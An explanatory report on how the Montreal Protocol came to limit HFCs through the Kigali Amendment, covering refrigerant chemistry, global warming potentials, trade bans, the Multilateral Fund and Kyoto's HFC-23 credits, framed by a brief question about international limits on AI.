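# The Kigali Amendment: how the ozone treaty came to limit HFCs, and what that suggests for limits on AI

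## What HFCs are and how the ozone treaty works

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are synthetic gases used mainly as refrigerants in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not harm the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation, but they are strong greenhouse gases. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to cut them by amending the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). HFCs are the first gases limited under the Protocol that do not themselves deplete ozone. States that ratify the Kigali Amendment commit to cutting their HFCs by 80 or 85 per cent from a national reference level, on schedules that end between 2036 and 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment*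 (2026).

### How a refrigerant cools, and how it escapes

A refrigerator moves heat from its cabinet into the kitchen. Liquid refrigerant at low pressure evaporates in a coil inside the cabinet and absorbs heat, as sweat does when it evaporates from skin. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which raises its pressure and temperature, and pushes it into a second coil outside the cabinet. There the vapour releases its heat into the kitchen and condenses. The liquid passes through a narrow valve, which lowers its pressure, and the cycle begins again. An air conditioner moves heat from a room to the outdoors in the same way.

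The cycle does not use up the refrigerant, so a machine that never leaked would release nothing if its owner had the gas destroyed at the end. But engineers keep the circuit at a higher pressure than the surrounding air to stop air from seeping in, so refrigerant leaks out through any worn seal or cracked joint. More escapes during careless repairs, and the rest escapes when someone scraps the machine without recovering the gas.

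Supermarkets are among the worst cases because their systems hold a large charge of refrigerant and tend to leak a lot of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has estimated that a centralised supermarket system can emit as much as 25 per cent of its charge in a year, equivalent to a full refill every four years. *Refrigerant leaks in supermarkets*, a page by the International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR), cites a 2011 report in which the average was also 25 per cent, compared with around 13 per cent for companies in an EPA programme to reduce leaks. Those companies had chosen to take part, so the gap may overstate the programme's effect, but it suggests that much of the leakage is avoidable. Leakage also explains why demand for a refrigerant outlasts sales of the machines that use it, since owners keep buying gas to top up old equipment for many years.

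Cooling is the largest use of HFCs. They also create the bubbles in insulating foam, propel sprays (including asthma inhalers), put out fires, and serve as raw material for other chemicals.

### Four families of gas

The first refrigerants in household machines included ammonia, sulphur dioxide and propane, each toxic, smelly or flammable. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which came to market in the early 1930s, had none of these drawbacks. They are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, and they are very stable. This stability made them safe to use at home, but it also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a further reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy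 thousands of ozone molecules.

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen as well. The hydrogen makes the molecule easier to break down, so most of the gas decays in the lower atmosphere before its chlorine can reach the ozone layer. HCFC-22, for decades the standard gas in air conditioners, destroys about a twentieth as much ozone per kilogram as CFC-12, the standard gas in refrigerators. That made HCFCs a useful stopgap for countries giving up CFCs.

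HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine at all. Industry chose them as replacements for that reason, according to NOAA's *How has the protection of climate by the Montreal Protocol expanded beyond ...* (2022), a primer from the US oceanic and atmospheric agency. HFC-134a took over from CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars. In air conditioners, much of HCFC-22's place went to R-410A, a blend of two HFCs. (The letter R, for refrigerant, precedes the number of any cooling gas or blend.)

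The newest family, the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), is made of hydrogen, fluorine and carbon, so chemists class HFOs as a kind of HFC. But two of their carbon atoms share a double bond, which reacts readily in the lower atmosphere. NOAA gives the lifetime of HFO-1234yf as 12 days, against 14 years for HFC-134a, the gas it replaces, so HFO-1234yf has little time to trap heat. Engineers have also returned to ammonia, propane and carbon dioxide, which were in use before CFCs existed, as low-warming alternatives, though these still have their old drawbacks of toxicity, flammability or high pressure.

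### Global warming potential and CO2-equivalent

To put a single limit on gases of such different strengths, the parties need a common unit. They use tonnes of CO2-equivalent, calculated by multiplying the tonnes of a gas by its global warming potential (GWP). A gas's GWP is the warming that one tonne of it causes over 100 years, divided by the warming that one tonne of carbon dioxide causes over the same period. If a supermarket holds one tonne of a refrigerant with a GWP of 4,000 and loses a quarter of it in a year, it emits the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

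The GWPs below are the treaty's own, as listed in *Global Warming Potential (GWP) of Refrigerants*, a fact sheet from the UN Environment Programme's OzonAction. The value for HFO-1234yf, which is not on the treaty's list of controlled gases, comes from NOAA. Ozone-depleting potential is the equivalent scale for damage to the ozone layer, with CFC-12 set at 1.

| Gas | Where it occurs | Ozone-depleting potential | GWP |
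|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Older refrigerators and car air conditioners | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | Older air conditioners | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | Refrigerators, car air conditioners | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFC-32 | Air conditioners, alone or in blends | 0 | 675 |
| HFC-125 | Blends such as R-410A | 0 | 3,500 |
| HFC-23 | Mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22 | 0 | 14,800 |
| HFO-1234yf | Substitute for HFC-134a | 0 | below 1 |

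GWP values depend on convention as much as measurement. Scientists revise them with each major assessment, and they vary greatly with the period chosen. In the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, HFC-134a had a GWP of 3,830 over 20 years, 1,430 over 100 and 435 over 500. The uncertainty is also wide. A 2011 estimate for HCFC-22 was 1,790, plus or minus 630. Countries' reports can be compared only if they use the same figures, so the parties wrote one set into the treaty and must all use it, even where later research has produced different values. NOAA, for instance, now gives 1,470 for HFC-134a.

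The GWP of a blend is the average of its components, weighted by mass. R-410A is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125:

0.5 × 675 + 0.5 × 3,500 = 2,087.5, or about 2,088.

A country with a quota of one million tonnes of CO2-equivalent could supply its market with about 479 tonnes of R-410A (1,000,000 ÷ 2,087.5) or about 1,481 tonnes of pure HFC-32 (1,000,000 ÷ 675), roughly three times as much. The quota limits CO2-equivalent, not the amount of cooling, so a country can meet a good part of its obligation by changing which gas it buys.

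The table also shows how the ozone treaty affected the climate before anyone used it for that purpose. A kilogram of HFC-134a causes about 87 per cent less warming than a kilogram of the CFC-12 it replaced. Replacing HCFC-22 with R-410A ended the remaining ozone damage from new air conditioners but raised the warming per kilogram by about 15 per cent, from a global warming potential of 1,810 to 2,088.

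HFCs are still a small part of the climate problem. NOAA reports that in 2019 the HFCs in the atmosphere had less than 1 per cent of the warming effect of the other long-lived greenhouse gases combined. Their share of current emissions is larger because most of the HFCs have yet to accumulate in the atmosphere. It is about 2 per cent, according to *Kigali*, the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's page introducing the amendment. Governments were worried about the growth, which without controls exceeded 10 per cent a year, a rate at which a quantity doubles in about seven years.

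### What the treaty counts, and for whom

Nobody can meter the leaks from hundreds of millions of machines. The parties to the Montreal Protocol instead limit the supply of gas, at the factories that make it and the ports where it crosses borders. Each party that makes HFCs has a limit on production, and every party has a limit on consumption, a word with a special meaning here:

consumption = production + imports − exports.

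Under the treaty, a country that makes 100 tonnes of a gas, imports 30 and exports 50 has consumed 80, even if no one has put the gas into a machine yet. Production excludes gas destroyed by an approved method and gas that factories turn entirely into other chemicals. It also excludes recycled gas, so a country can service old equipment with refrigerant recovered from scrapped machines without using up its limit.

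This definition has two consequences that recur throughout the history of HFCs. First, consumption can fall well before emissions do, because the gas in a new air conditioner counts in the year the gas is produced or imported but may leak out over the following decade or two. Second, gas inside a finished product is not a "controlled substance" under Article 1, so when a country imports air conditioners already filled with R-410A, the gas counts toward the consumption of the country that filled them, not the importer's.

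The obligations also differ between countries. Article 5 gives special treatment to any developing country whose annual consumption of CFCs and halons (fire-fighting gases that also destroy ozone) was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. About three-quarters of the parties qualify, including China, India and Brazil. Because the test is based on the use of ozone-depleting gases in the last century, a country keeps the status even if it grows rich or becomes a large producer of HFCs.

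Article 5 status gave countries a ten-year delay in meeting the original controls. For HFCs it gives them later deadlines, a later reference period and a claim on financial help. Under Article 5, these countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the effective delivery of finance and technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the Secretariat. The other parties must then meet to consider its case, and may not start non-compliance procedures against it before that meeting.

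### Amendments and adjustments

The parties can change their obligations in two ways, and the difference between them affects how far a state commits itself when it ratifies.

An amendment adds something new to the treaty, such as a family of gases it did not cover before. It binds only the states that ratify it. Governments had to amend the treaty at Kigali because none of its lists included HFCs. Under Article 4, a state counts as a "State not party" for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. A state that declines to ratify the Kigali Amendment is therefore a non-party for HFCs, but it can remain a full party to the rest of the Protocol.

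An adjustment changes the controls on gases already on the lists. The parties can use it to speed up a schedule, deepen a cut or revise a GWP. They must circulate the proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting, provided that this includes majorities of both the Article 5 parties and the others. The decision normally takes effect six months after official notification. It then binds every party to the control concerned, including any that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments. For example, the parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The Secretary-General announced in a notice to governments, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (United Nations, 1996), that the changes to three of the treaty's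 lists would enter into force for all parties on 5 August 1996.

A state that ratifies the Kigali Amendment thus accepts both the schedule in the text and the possibility that later meetings will tighten it, even over that state's objection. Such a change requires separate majorities of developing and developed countries, so either group can block it, but no single country can.

### Why agreement is hard, and the puzzle of HFCs

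Agreements of this kind face what economists call the free-rider problem. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and cutting emissions costs a country 3 units but brings each of the ten, itself included, a benefit worth 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 3, for a net gain of 7. But a country that stays out while the other nine cut gains 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, each country is better off by 2 if it doesn't cut, and if they all reason this way, no country cuts and none of them benefits. A treaty does not by itself change these incentives, because no state has to join.

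Several things could change these payoffs. Parties could impose a penalty of more than 2 on outsiders, for instance by refusing to trade with them, or they could pay reluctant countries to take part. Cheap substitutes might bring the cost of a cut below 1, so that each country would gain by cutting even if it acted alone. Governments might also value the benefit more highly because their citizens can see the damage and know what is causing it.

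CFCs fitted that last description fairly well. By 1985 scientists had measured a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and pictures of the "hole" soon reached the public, along with warnings about skin cancer. The warming from HFCs, by contrast, mixes with the much larger warming from carbon dioxide and methane, so no one can trace a particular heatwave or flood to leaking air conditioners. In 2016 most of the harm at issue was a projection for later in the century. Yet most states accepted binding cuts, including many whose demand for cooling was rising fast. They may have done so because of the treaty's penalties and payments, because the cuts were cheap, or because they could use an institution already built in response to the visible damage from CFCs. The reason matters for artificial intelligence too, because governments now face proposals for international limits on it, and the gravest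 harms that people fear from it have not happened either.

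## How the ozone treaty acquired trade bans, a fund and substitutes, 1974 to 1999

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The first warning about CFCs was based on chemistry, not on measured damage to the ozone layer. Richard Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, described its origin to the US Senate eighteen years after he had led the American delegation in the ozone talks. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying emissions from space rockets, proposed that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades, but they knew of very little free chlorine there. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a large source, because CFCs survive the lower atmosphere intact and break down in the stratosphere. Other scientists and businesses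 fiercely criticized their paper, but the two shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

The idea was also hard to test. Ozone makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, and its concentration varies with the day, the season and the solar cycle, so researchers had to find a slow decline within much larger swings. In 1977 the US Congress nevertheless empowered the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger public health, so the agency did not have to prove damage first. Internationally, governments agreed in the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) to cooperate on research, but they did not commit to any cuts.

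In May 1985, two months after the convention, British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted this. The scientists had hesitated to publish figures that looked so improbable, and American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because their software discarded readings far outside the expected range.

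Formal negotiations on cuts opened in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level and later to 50 per cent.

### What governments knew when they signed

Very little of the harm had been proven at that point. Benedick told the senators that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and that models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. The Antarctic hole was alarming, but most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

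Benedick had some reason to present his own treaty as an act of foresight, but his opponents in Washington described the evidence in much the same way at the time. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, includes a February 1987 memo in which Paul Gigot, then a White House fellow, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who opposed the additional 30 per cent cut. Some opponents of controls drew ridicule for suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. On 18 June President Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. Within a week he had approved every position the State Department and the EPA supported, probably swayed in part by a cost-benefit analysis from his economic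 advisers.

Still, the hole did influence the talks. Robert Reinstein negotiated the articles on controls, trade and developing countries for the United States. In an oral history for ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, he called the hole's discovery one of the big events affecting the talks. He recalled that the Nordic countries and New Zealand were especially worried, because ozone loss was greatest near the poles and light-skinned people run the highest risk of skin cancer. The paper *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also lists a tangible and easily explained danger among the reasons for the Protocol's success. Governments in 1987 had a theory and satellite pictures that everyone could see, but they had no evidence of harm to people and no agreement on what had caused the hole.

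That evidence began to arrive almost at once. While diplomats were finishing the text in Montreal, an expedition was flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere. About two weeks after the signing, the expedition announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review of all earlier measurements, concluded that ozone over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan had fallen by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986. It also attributed the collapse over Antarctica to CFCs and halons. The models behind the Protocol had predicted neither loss, so the agreed cuts were probably too small. Scientists now calculated that chlorine would have to fall from three parts per billion to about two, its level in the early 1970s, for the hole to close.

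The main producing countries accepted a 50 per cent cut before there was proof of damage, so that proof cannot explain the first agreement. It may well have helped with everything that followed. The treaty took effect in January 1989, and the decision to eliminate CFCs altogether and the accession of China and India came later still.

### Article 4 and trade with outsiders

A cut that bound only some countries might have moved the industry to others. Reinstein gave ADST the example of a small refrigerator. In 1987 the substitutes for CFCs cost more and worked slightly less well, so a refrigerator made without CFCs needed thicker walls. A manufacturer in a country outside the treaty could have kept using CFCs and undersold its American competitors in their own market. Reinstein was thinking of South Korea. The United States had urged South Korea to attend the talks because it was industrialising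 so quickly, but South Korea had sent no one.

Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade between parties and non-parties. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the text governments signed in 1987, and UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) gives the changes they made in London that year.

| What crosses the border | 1987 text | London Amendment, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons imported from a non-party | Ban within a year of the treaty's entry into force | Ban from 1 January 1990 |
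| CFCs and halons exported to a non-party | Ban from 1993, for developing-country parties only | Ban from 1993 for all parties |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators | List of products within three years, then an import ban | List by 1 January 1992, then an import ban |
| Products made with them but not containing them, such as microchips | Study within five years of whether a ban is feasible | Study by 1 January 1994 |
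| Technology for making or using them | Parties to discourage exports | Parties to discourage exports "to the fullest practicable extent" |

Parties also had to stop subsidising, insuring or guaranteeing exports of plants and equipment that would help a non-party produce the gases. Equipment for recycling or destroying the gases, or for developing substitutes, was exempt.

The 1987 text used its definition of consumption to discourage industrial countries from exporting to non-parties. From 1993, Article 3 no longer let a party subtract these exports when calculating its consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would have counted as consuming 80 tonnes before the change and 100 tonnes after it, so each tonne sold to a non-party now left one tonne less for the country's own market.

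That definition came out of a trade dispute. The European Community wanted to limit only production. Its manufacturers exported about 40 per cent of their output, so as limits tightened they could have cut exports to keep supplying European customers, leaving countries that depended on imports short. The United States wanted to limit the net supply to each market. Over dinner, Reinstein and a colleague from the European Commission decided that the only solution was to limit both production and net supply. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it.

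Article 4 also exempts a non-party from the trade bans if it has reported its data and a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls. The negotiators added this exemption because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main body of world trade rules, permits some environmental restrictions but not ones that discriminate between countries where the same conditions prevail. Reinstein recalled that only Colombia used the exemption. The economist Scott Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, thought that the bans still broke the GATT principle of non-discrimination, though no country had filed a complaint.

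Experts advised that a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them was impracticable, and the parties never adopted one. Electronics firms, for example, washed microchips in CFC solvent, but the finished chips contained none for customs officers to detect. Reinstein and Barrett both say that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions at all. This is very unlikely to be literally true of the bans on the chemicals themselves, because the treaty required parties to ban imports from non-parties by January 1990, before China, India and South Korea had joined. The claim is more plausible for the wider bans on products, since most states with much to lose had joined by the time those bans could affect trade.

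### How a trade ban changes the choice to join

Without penalties or payments, a country gains by staying out of a costly treaty whatever the others do. Barrett argues that trade sanctions can make joining more like a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the rest choose. Drivers choosing a side of the road are in such a game, because each wants to drive on the side that most others use.

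An illustration with ten equal countries shows how this works. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 5 and brings each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. Joining the treaty then has a net cost of 4. Now add a trade ban, and let each country lose 1 for every country on the other side of the treaty line. A country also benefits from the others' cuts, but it does so whether it joins or not, so that benefit makes no difference to its choice. If *n* of the other nine have joined, the remaining country compares:

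joining: −4 − (9 − *n*)

staying out: −*n*

Joining is better when 2*n* is greater than 13, which happens once seven others have joined. If a fund pays the 4, joining is better when 2*n* is greater than 9, so five others are enough.

| Others already in | Stay out | Join | Join, with the fund paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −13 | −9 |
| 4 | −4 | −9 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −8 | −4 |
| 6 | −6 | −7 | −3 |
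| 7 | −7 | −6 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −4 | 0 |

Once membership passes the threshold, countries keep joining because each new member gives those outside more reason to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same mechanism in the refrigerant trade. As more countries joined the Protocol, the market open to outsiders shrank until they had little choice but to follow. When all ten countries are in, each pays 5 and receives 10, a net gain of 5, so none wants to leave.

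But the situation in which nobody joins is just as stable. A country that joined alone would lose 13, so trade bans cannot start a treaty. Eight countries have to join at the same time, or six if there is a fund. Article 16 of the Protocol addressed this by delaying its entry into force until at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This is partly why Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe a link between trade and a global public good as "at best" a coordination game.

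The example also assumes that members will enforce the ban, although it hurts them too. If one country stays out, it loses 9 and each of the nine members loses 1, so the members would do better not to enforce it. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's threat was credible because of leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the agreement. Without the ban, members would have lost business to the outsider and seen their own cuts partly undone, so enforcing it served their interests. He doubts that such threats work everywhere, because heavier penalties usually do more harm to the countries that impose them and are therefore less credible. The parties also used the threat against an existing member. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its targets, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett thinks the hint worked.

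If five rich countries cover the costs of five poor ones through the fund, each donor bears a cost of 8. By the same comparison, a donor then gains by staying in only if all nine others are members. The fund therefore makes joining easy for recipients but riskier for donors. Barrett similarly argues that payments under the real treaty shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for other countries' cuts.

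Real countries are not equal, and a state that trades little with the members has little to fear from them. Ratification records can help show whether governments behaved as the model predicts. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) distinguishes treaties in which other countries' membership speeds up a government's decision from those in which it causes delay. Barrett's argument implies that membership sped up decisions on Montreal, while free-riding implies delay. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested statistically whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another and found little sign of either effect. It rejected free-riding as a motive for staying out and found little influence from a country's largest trading partners. Most governments seem to have decided without regard to what others did. *The Public Economics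 of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch) found something compatible for emissions. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in CFC cuts in the late 1980s, and the cuts looked like what each country would have made on its own.

These findings count against the idea that early members pulled in their trading partners one after another. They are weaker evidence that the trade bans had no effect. If every government expected nearly everyone to join, the threat of exclusion could have influenced all of them, even if none visibly responded when a particular partner ratified. An explanation of the modest early cuts also does not extend to the complete phase-out, which cost more and involved many poorer countries.

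### The London bargain of 1990

In June 1990 the parties met in London to strengthen the treaty. The sixty existing parties accounted for more than 90 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But a hundred members of the United Nations had not joined, and two of them, China and India, held over a third of the world's population. Both expected to make and use many more refrigerators. If those refrigerators used CFCs, they could in time offset much of the industrial countries' cuts.

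The 1987 text gave developing countries a ten-year delay but no dedicated funding. China and India made clear they would not join without finance and access to the new technology. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat had summed up the objection for Benedick: "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The two countries' size probably also strengthened their bargaining position, since a trade ban would hurt a country with a large home market less than an exporter such as South Korea.

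Developing countries that had already joined also had complaints. One representative told the London meeting that his government had to turn investors away because of its CFC quota. Another complained that rich countries were passing laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology while claiming they could not guarantee the transfer of harmless technology, which private companies owned. Donors set conditions too. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least $9 million over three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. One large prospective contributor accepted the plan provided that it created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations.

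The outcome was a new Article 10, which set up the Multilateral Fund. The Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of the controls for Article 5 parties, and the money must come on top of other aid. An incremental cost is the extra amount a country spends because of the treaty. If replacing a factory's worn-out production line would cost $1 million anyway, and a line that works without CFCs costs $1.3 million, the incremental cost is $300,000. The costs must also be "agreed", which means that the parties decide which categories count. The parties top up the Fund every three years, based on an estimate of developing countries' needs by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the treaty's expert body on substitutes and costs, according to the Multilateral Fund.

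The rule limited what donors might owe, and it soon constrained recipients. In the Fund's early years, the Indian Institute of Chemical Technology in Hyderabad asked for support for a $2.8 million project to make HFC-134a by its own process. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* reports that officials deemed the project ineligible because the plant would not replace an existing one. Indian critics took this to mean that the Fund would pay India to buy technology from multinationals but not to develop its own. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put the net cost of India's phase-out at about $1.6 billion, against some $24 million that the Fund had approved over four years. This exaggerates the gap, since it compares the cost of the whole phase-out with the first few years of grants, but the complaint that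 the definition left out many real costs was common.

The London meeting also changed the treaty's voting rules. Under the 1987 text, a majority that adjusted the controls had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the biggest users of CFCs a veto. The parties replaced this with a rule that still applies, which requires separate majorities among developing countries and among the other countries. Decisions on the Fund follow the same rule, and its executive committee has seven members from each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide payments or their terms alone. The parties also added the clause that makes developing countries' compliance depend on effective help.

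Barrett argues that the payments make the trade bans easier to justify. A poor country that gains little from protecting the ozone layer is not free-riding when it stays out of the treaty, so penalizing it would look like bullying. That objection is much weaker if other countries cover its costs.

Seventeen countries joined within about a year, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. China acceded in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund is the most obvious reason, because both had asked for it and joined once they had it. But the ban on exports to non-parties was also due to begin in 1993, and the scientific evidence had become far stronger since 1987, so we cannot tell from the accessions alone how much each factor contributed. The first limit on developing countries' CFCs, a freeze, took effect in 1999. edie's *Developing countries begin freeze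 on CFCs* reported that the Fund had by then paid out about $900 million to more than 110 countries.

### Why DuPont and other producers came to support controls

For years the makers of CFCs disputed the science. DuPont, the largest of them, an American company, said in 1975 that it would stop production only if a worldwide scientific consensus emerged and regulators acted, according to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone*, a short history on a personal blog. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, announced that it would accept international controls. Benedick attributed this decision to pragmatism as scientific agreement grew, but there were also commercial reasons to accept controls.

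The State Department warned in 1987 that if the treaty talks failed, the courts would probably compel the EPA to impose cuts on the United States alone. American producers would then face a limit that their foreign competitors escaped. An international limit, with trade bans against countries outside the treaty, was therefore better for them.

DuPont was also ahead in the search for substitutes, chiefly HCFCs and HFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its profits, most of its patents on them had expired, and it could expect better margins on new gases. Its British rival, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), did not yet have substitutes. Reinstein thought the dispute between the United States and the European Community was partly a trade contest on behalf of companies at different stages of developing substitutes. Benedick likewise accused the Community of relying on the claims of ICI,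 France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. His delegation once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the companies that made the harmful chemicals were also best placed to make their replacements, and that the treaty opened a market for the new products as it closed the old one. This was an unusual position for a regulated industry. Quotas made CFCs scarce, so customers could not go on buying them cheaply. Without such limits, a company that invested in a more expensive substitute would have had few buyers.

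DuPont did not always want a phase-out. It had come to accept limits on growth, but in March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still told the Senate that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. The Trends Panel's findings that month made a complete phase-out far more likely, and DuPont then had more to gain by leading the change than by resisting it.

Once the direction was clear, innovation came quickly, much of it from the firms that used CFCs. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T, the telephone company, and a small Florida firm found that a solvent derived from citrus fruit could clean circuit boards. IBM, Motorola and the Canadian firm Nortel changed their manufacturing so they no longer needed CFCs. Benedick told the Senate that the 1987 targets had been beyond the best technology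 then available, and that solutions arrived sooner and cost much less than anyone had forecast.

The parties drew on this knowledge when they tightened the treaty. Industry experts served on TEAP alongside officials, and company chemists sat behind the negotiators to answer questions. When someone proposed in 1990 to control every form of the solvent trichloroethane, Reinstein asked the chemists behind him how the forms differed. He learned that only one of the two harmed ozone and that they had quite different uses. This arrangement gave the companies influence over the rules, but it also let governments learn of a workable substitute early enough to base a deadline on it.

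In London the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996 and added a slower phase-out of HCFCs. Each decision enlarged the market for HFCs. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had told the London meeting that industry should be given a clear signal to develop substitutes that neither depleted ozone nor warmed the climate. HFCs did not deplete ozone, but they did warm the climate, and the treaty set no limit on them.

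## HFCs under the climate treaty, and the campaign to move them, 1997 to 2015

### One family of gases among six

The first international limits to cover HFCs came from the climate negotiations. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adopted in 1992, deals with greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol does not control, so it covered HFCs but not CFCs or HCFCs. The convention set no binding cuts, but in December 1997 governments meeting in Kyoto, Japan, agreed on a protocol that did.

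Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries accepted caps on their emissions for 2008 to 2012, while developing countries had none. The caps were typically 5 to 8 per cent below 1990 levels, according to *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2006), a Stanford University study. Each cap applied to a country's combined emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, HFCs, perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride, measured in CO2-equivalent.

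This gave governments little reason to single out HFCs. Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, including 10 million tonnes from HFCs, and must cut its total by 5 per cent. If its HFC emissions stay level, it must cut the other gases by 25 million tonnes. If they double, it must cut the other gases by 35 million. The extra cuts would cost money, but the government could make them by closing a couple of coal-fired power stations, without requiring anything of the refrigerant industry.

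A gas also counted under the Kyoto Protocol only when it escaped in a country with a cap. A German factory could sell HFC-134a to Egypt without adding to Germany's total, and gas sealed into a refrigerator in Germany might not leak until after 2012. The United States, where two of the largest producers had their headquarters, never ratified the protocol. Some governments restricted particular uses of HFCs to help meet their targets, but the protocol did not require any company to make less of them.

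### A waste gas worth more than the product

Kyoto did direct a great deal of money towards one HFC that almost nobody wanted. Under the protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent it cut from what emissions would otherwise have been. A government or company in a developed country could buy the credit and emit one more tonne itself. Economists expected the money to pay mainly for clean energy, because building an efficient power station in a growing economy costs less than scrapping a rich country's old one early.

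Some of the cheapest cuts were in factories making HCFC-22. They react chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, and fluorine usually replaces two of the three chlorine atoms in each chloroform molecule. In a few molecules it replaces all three, which produces HFC-23. Wara gives a range of 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The major producers in developed countries had chosen to capture and destroy the gas, but those in developing countries vented it. Kyoto's rules used an older global warming potential for HFC-23 of 11,700 (the ozone treaty now uses 14,800), so a factory that burned one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

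The sums below apply Wara's prices and costs to a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year.

| Item | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 3% of 10,000 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Credits for destroying it | 300 × 11,700 | 3.51 million |
| Income from credits | 3.51 million × €9 | €31.6 million |
| Income from selling HCFC-22 | 10,000 tonnes × €1,600 | €16 million |
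| Cost of destroying HFC-23 | 300 tonnes × €2,950 | €0.9 million |

The factory could earn about twice as much from its waste as from its product. Destroying HFC-23 cost roughly 25 cents per tonne of CO2-equivalent, and the credit sold for €9. The credit's price depended on the European Union's carbon market, where power stations and factories needed permits to emit carbon dioxide, not on the cost of burning HFC-23. The price later peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

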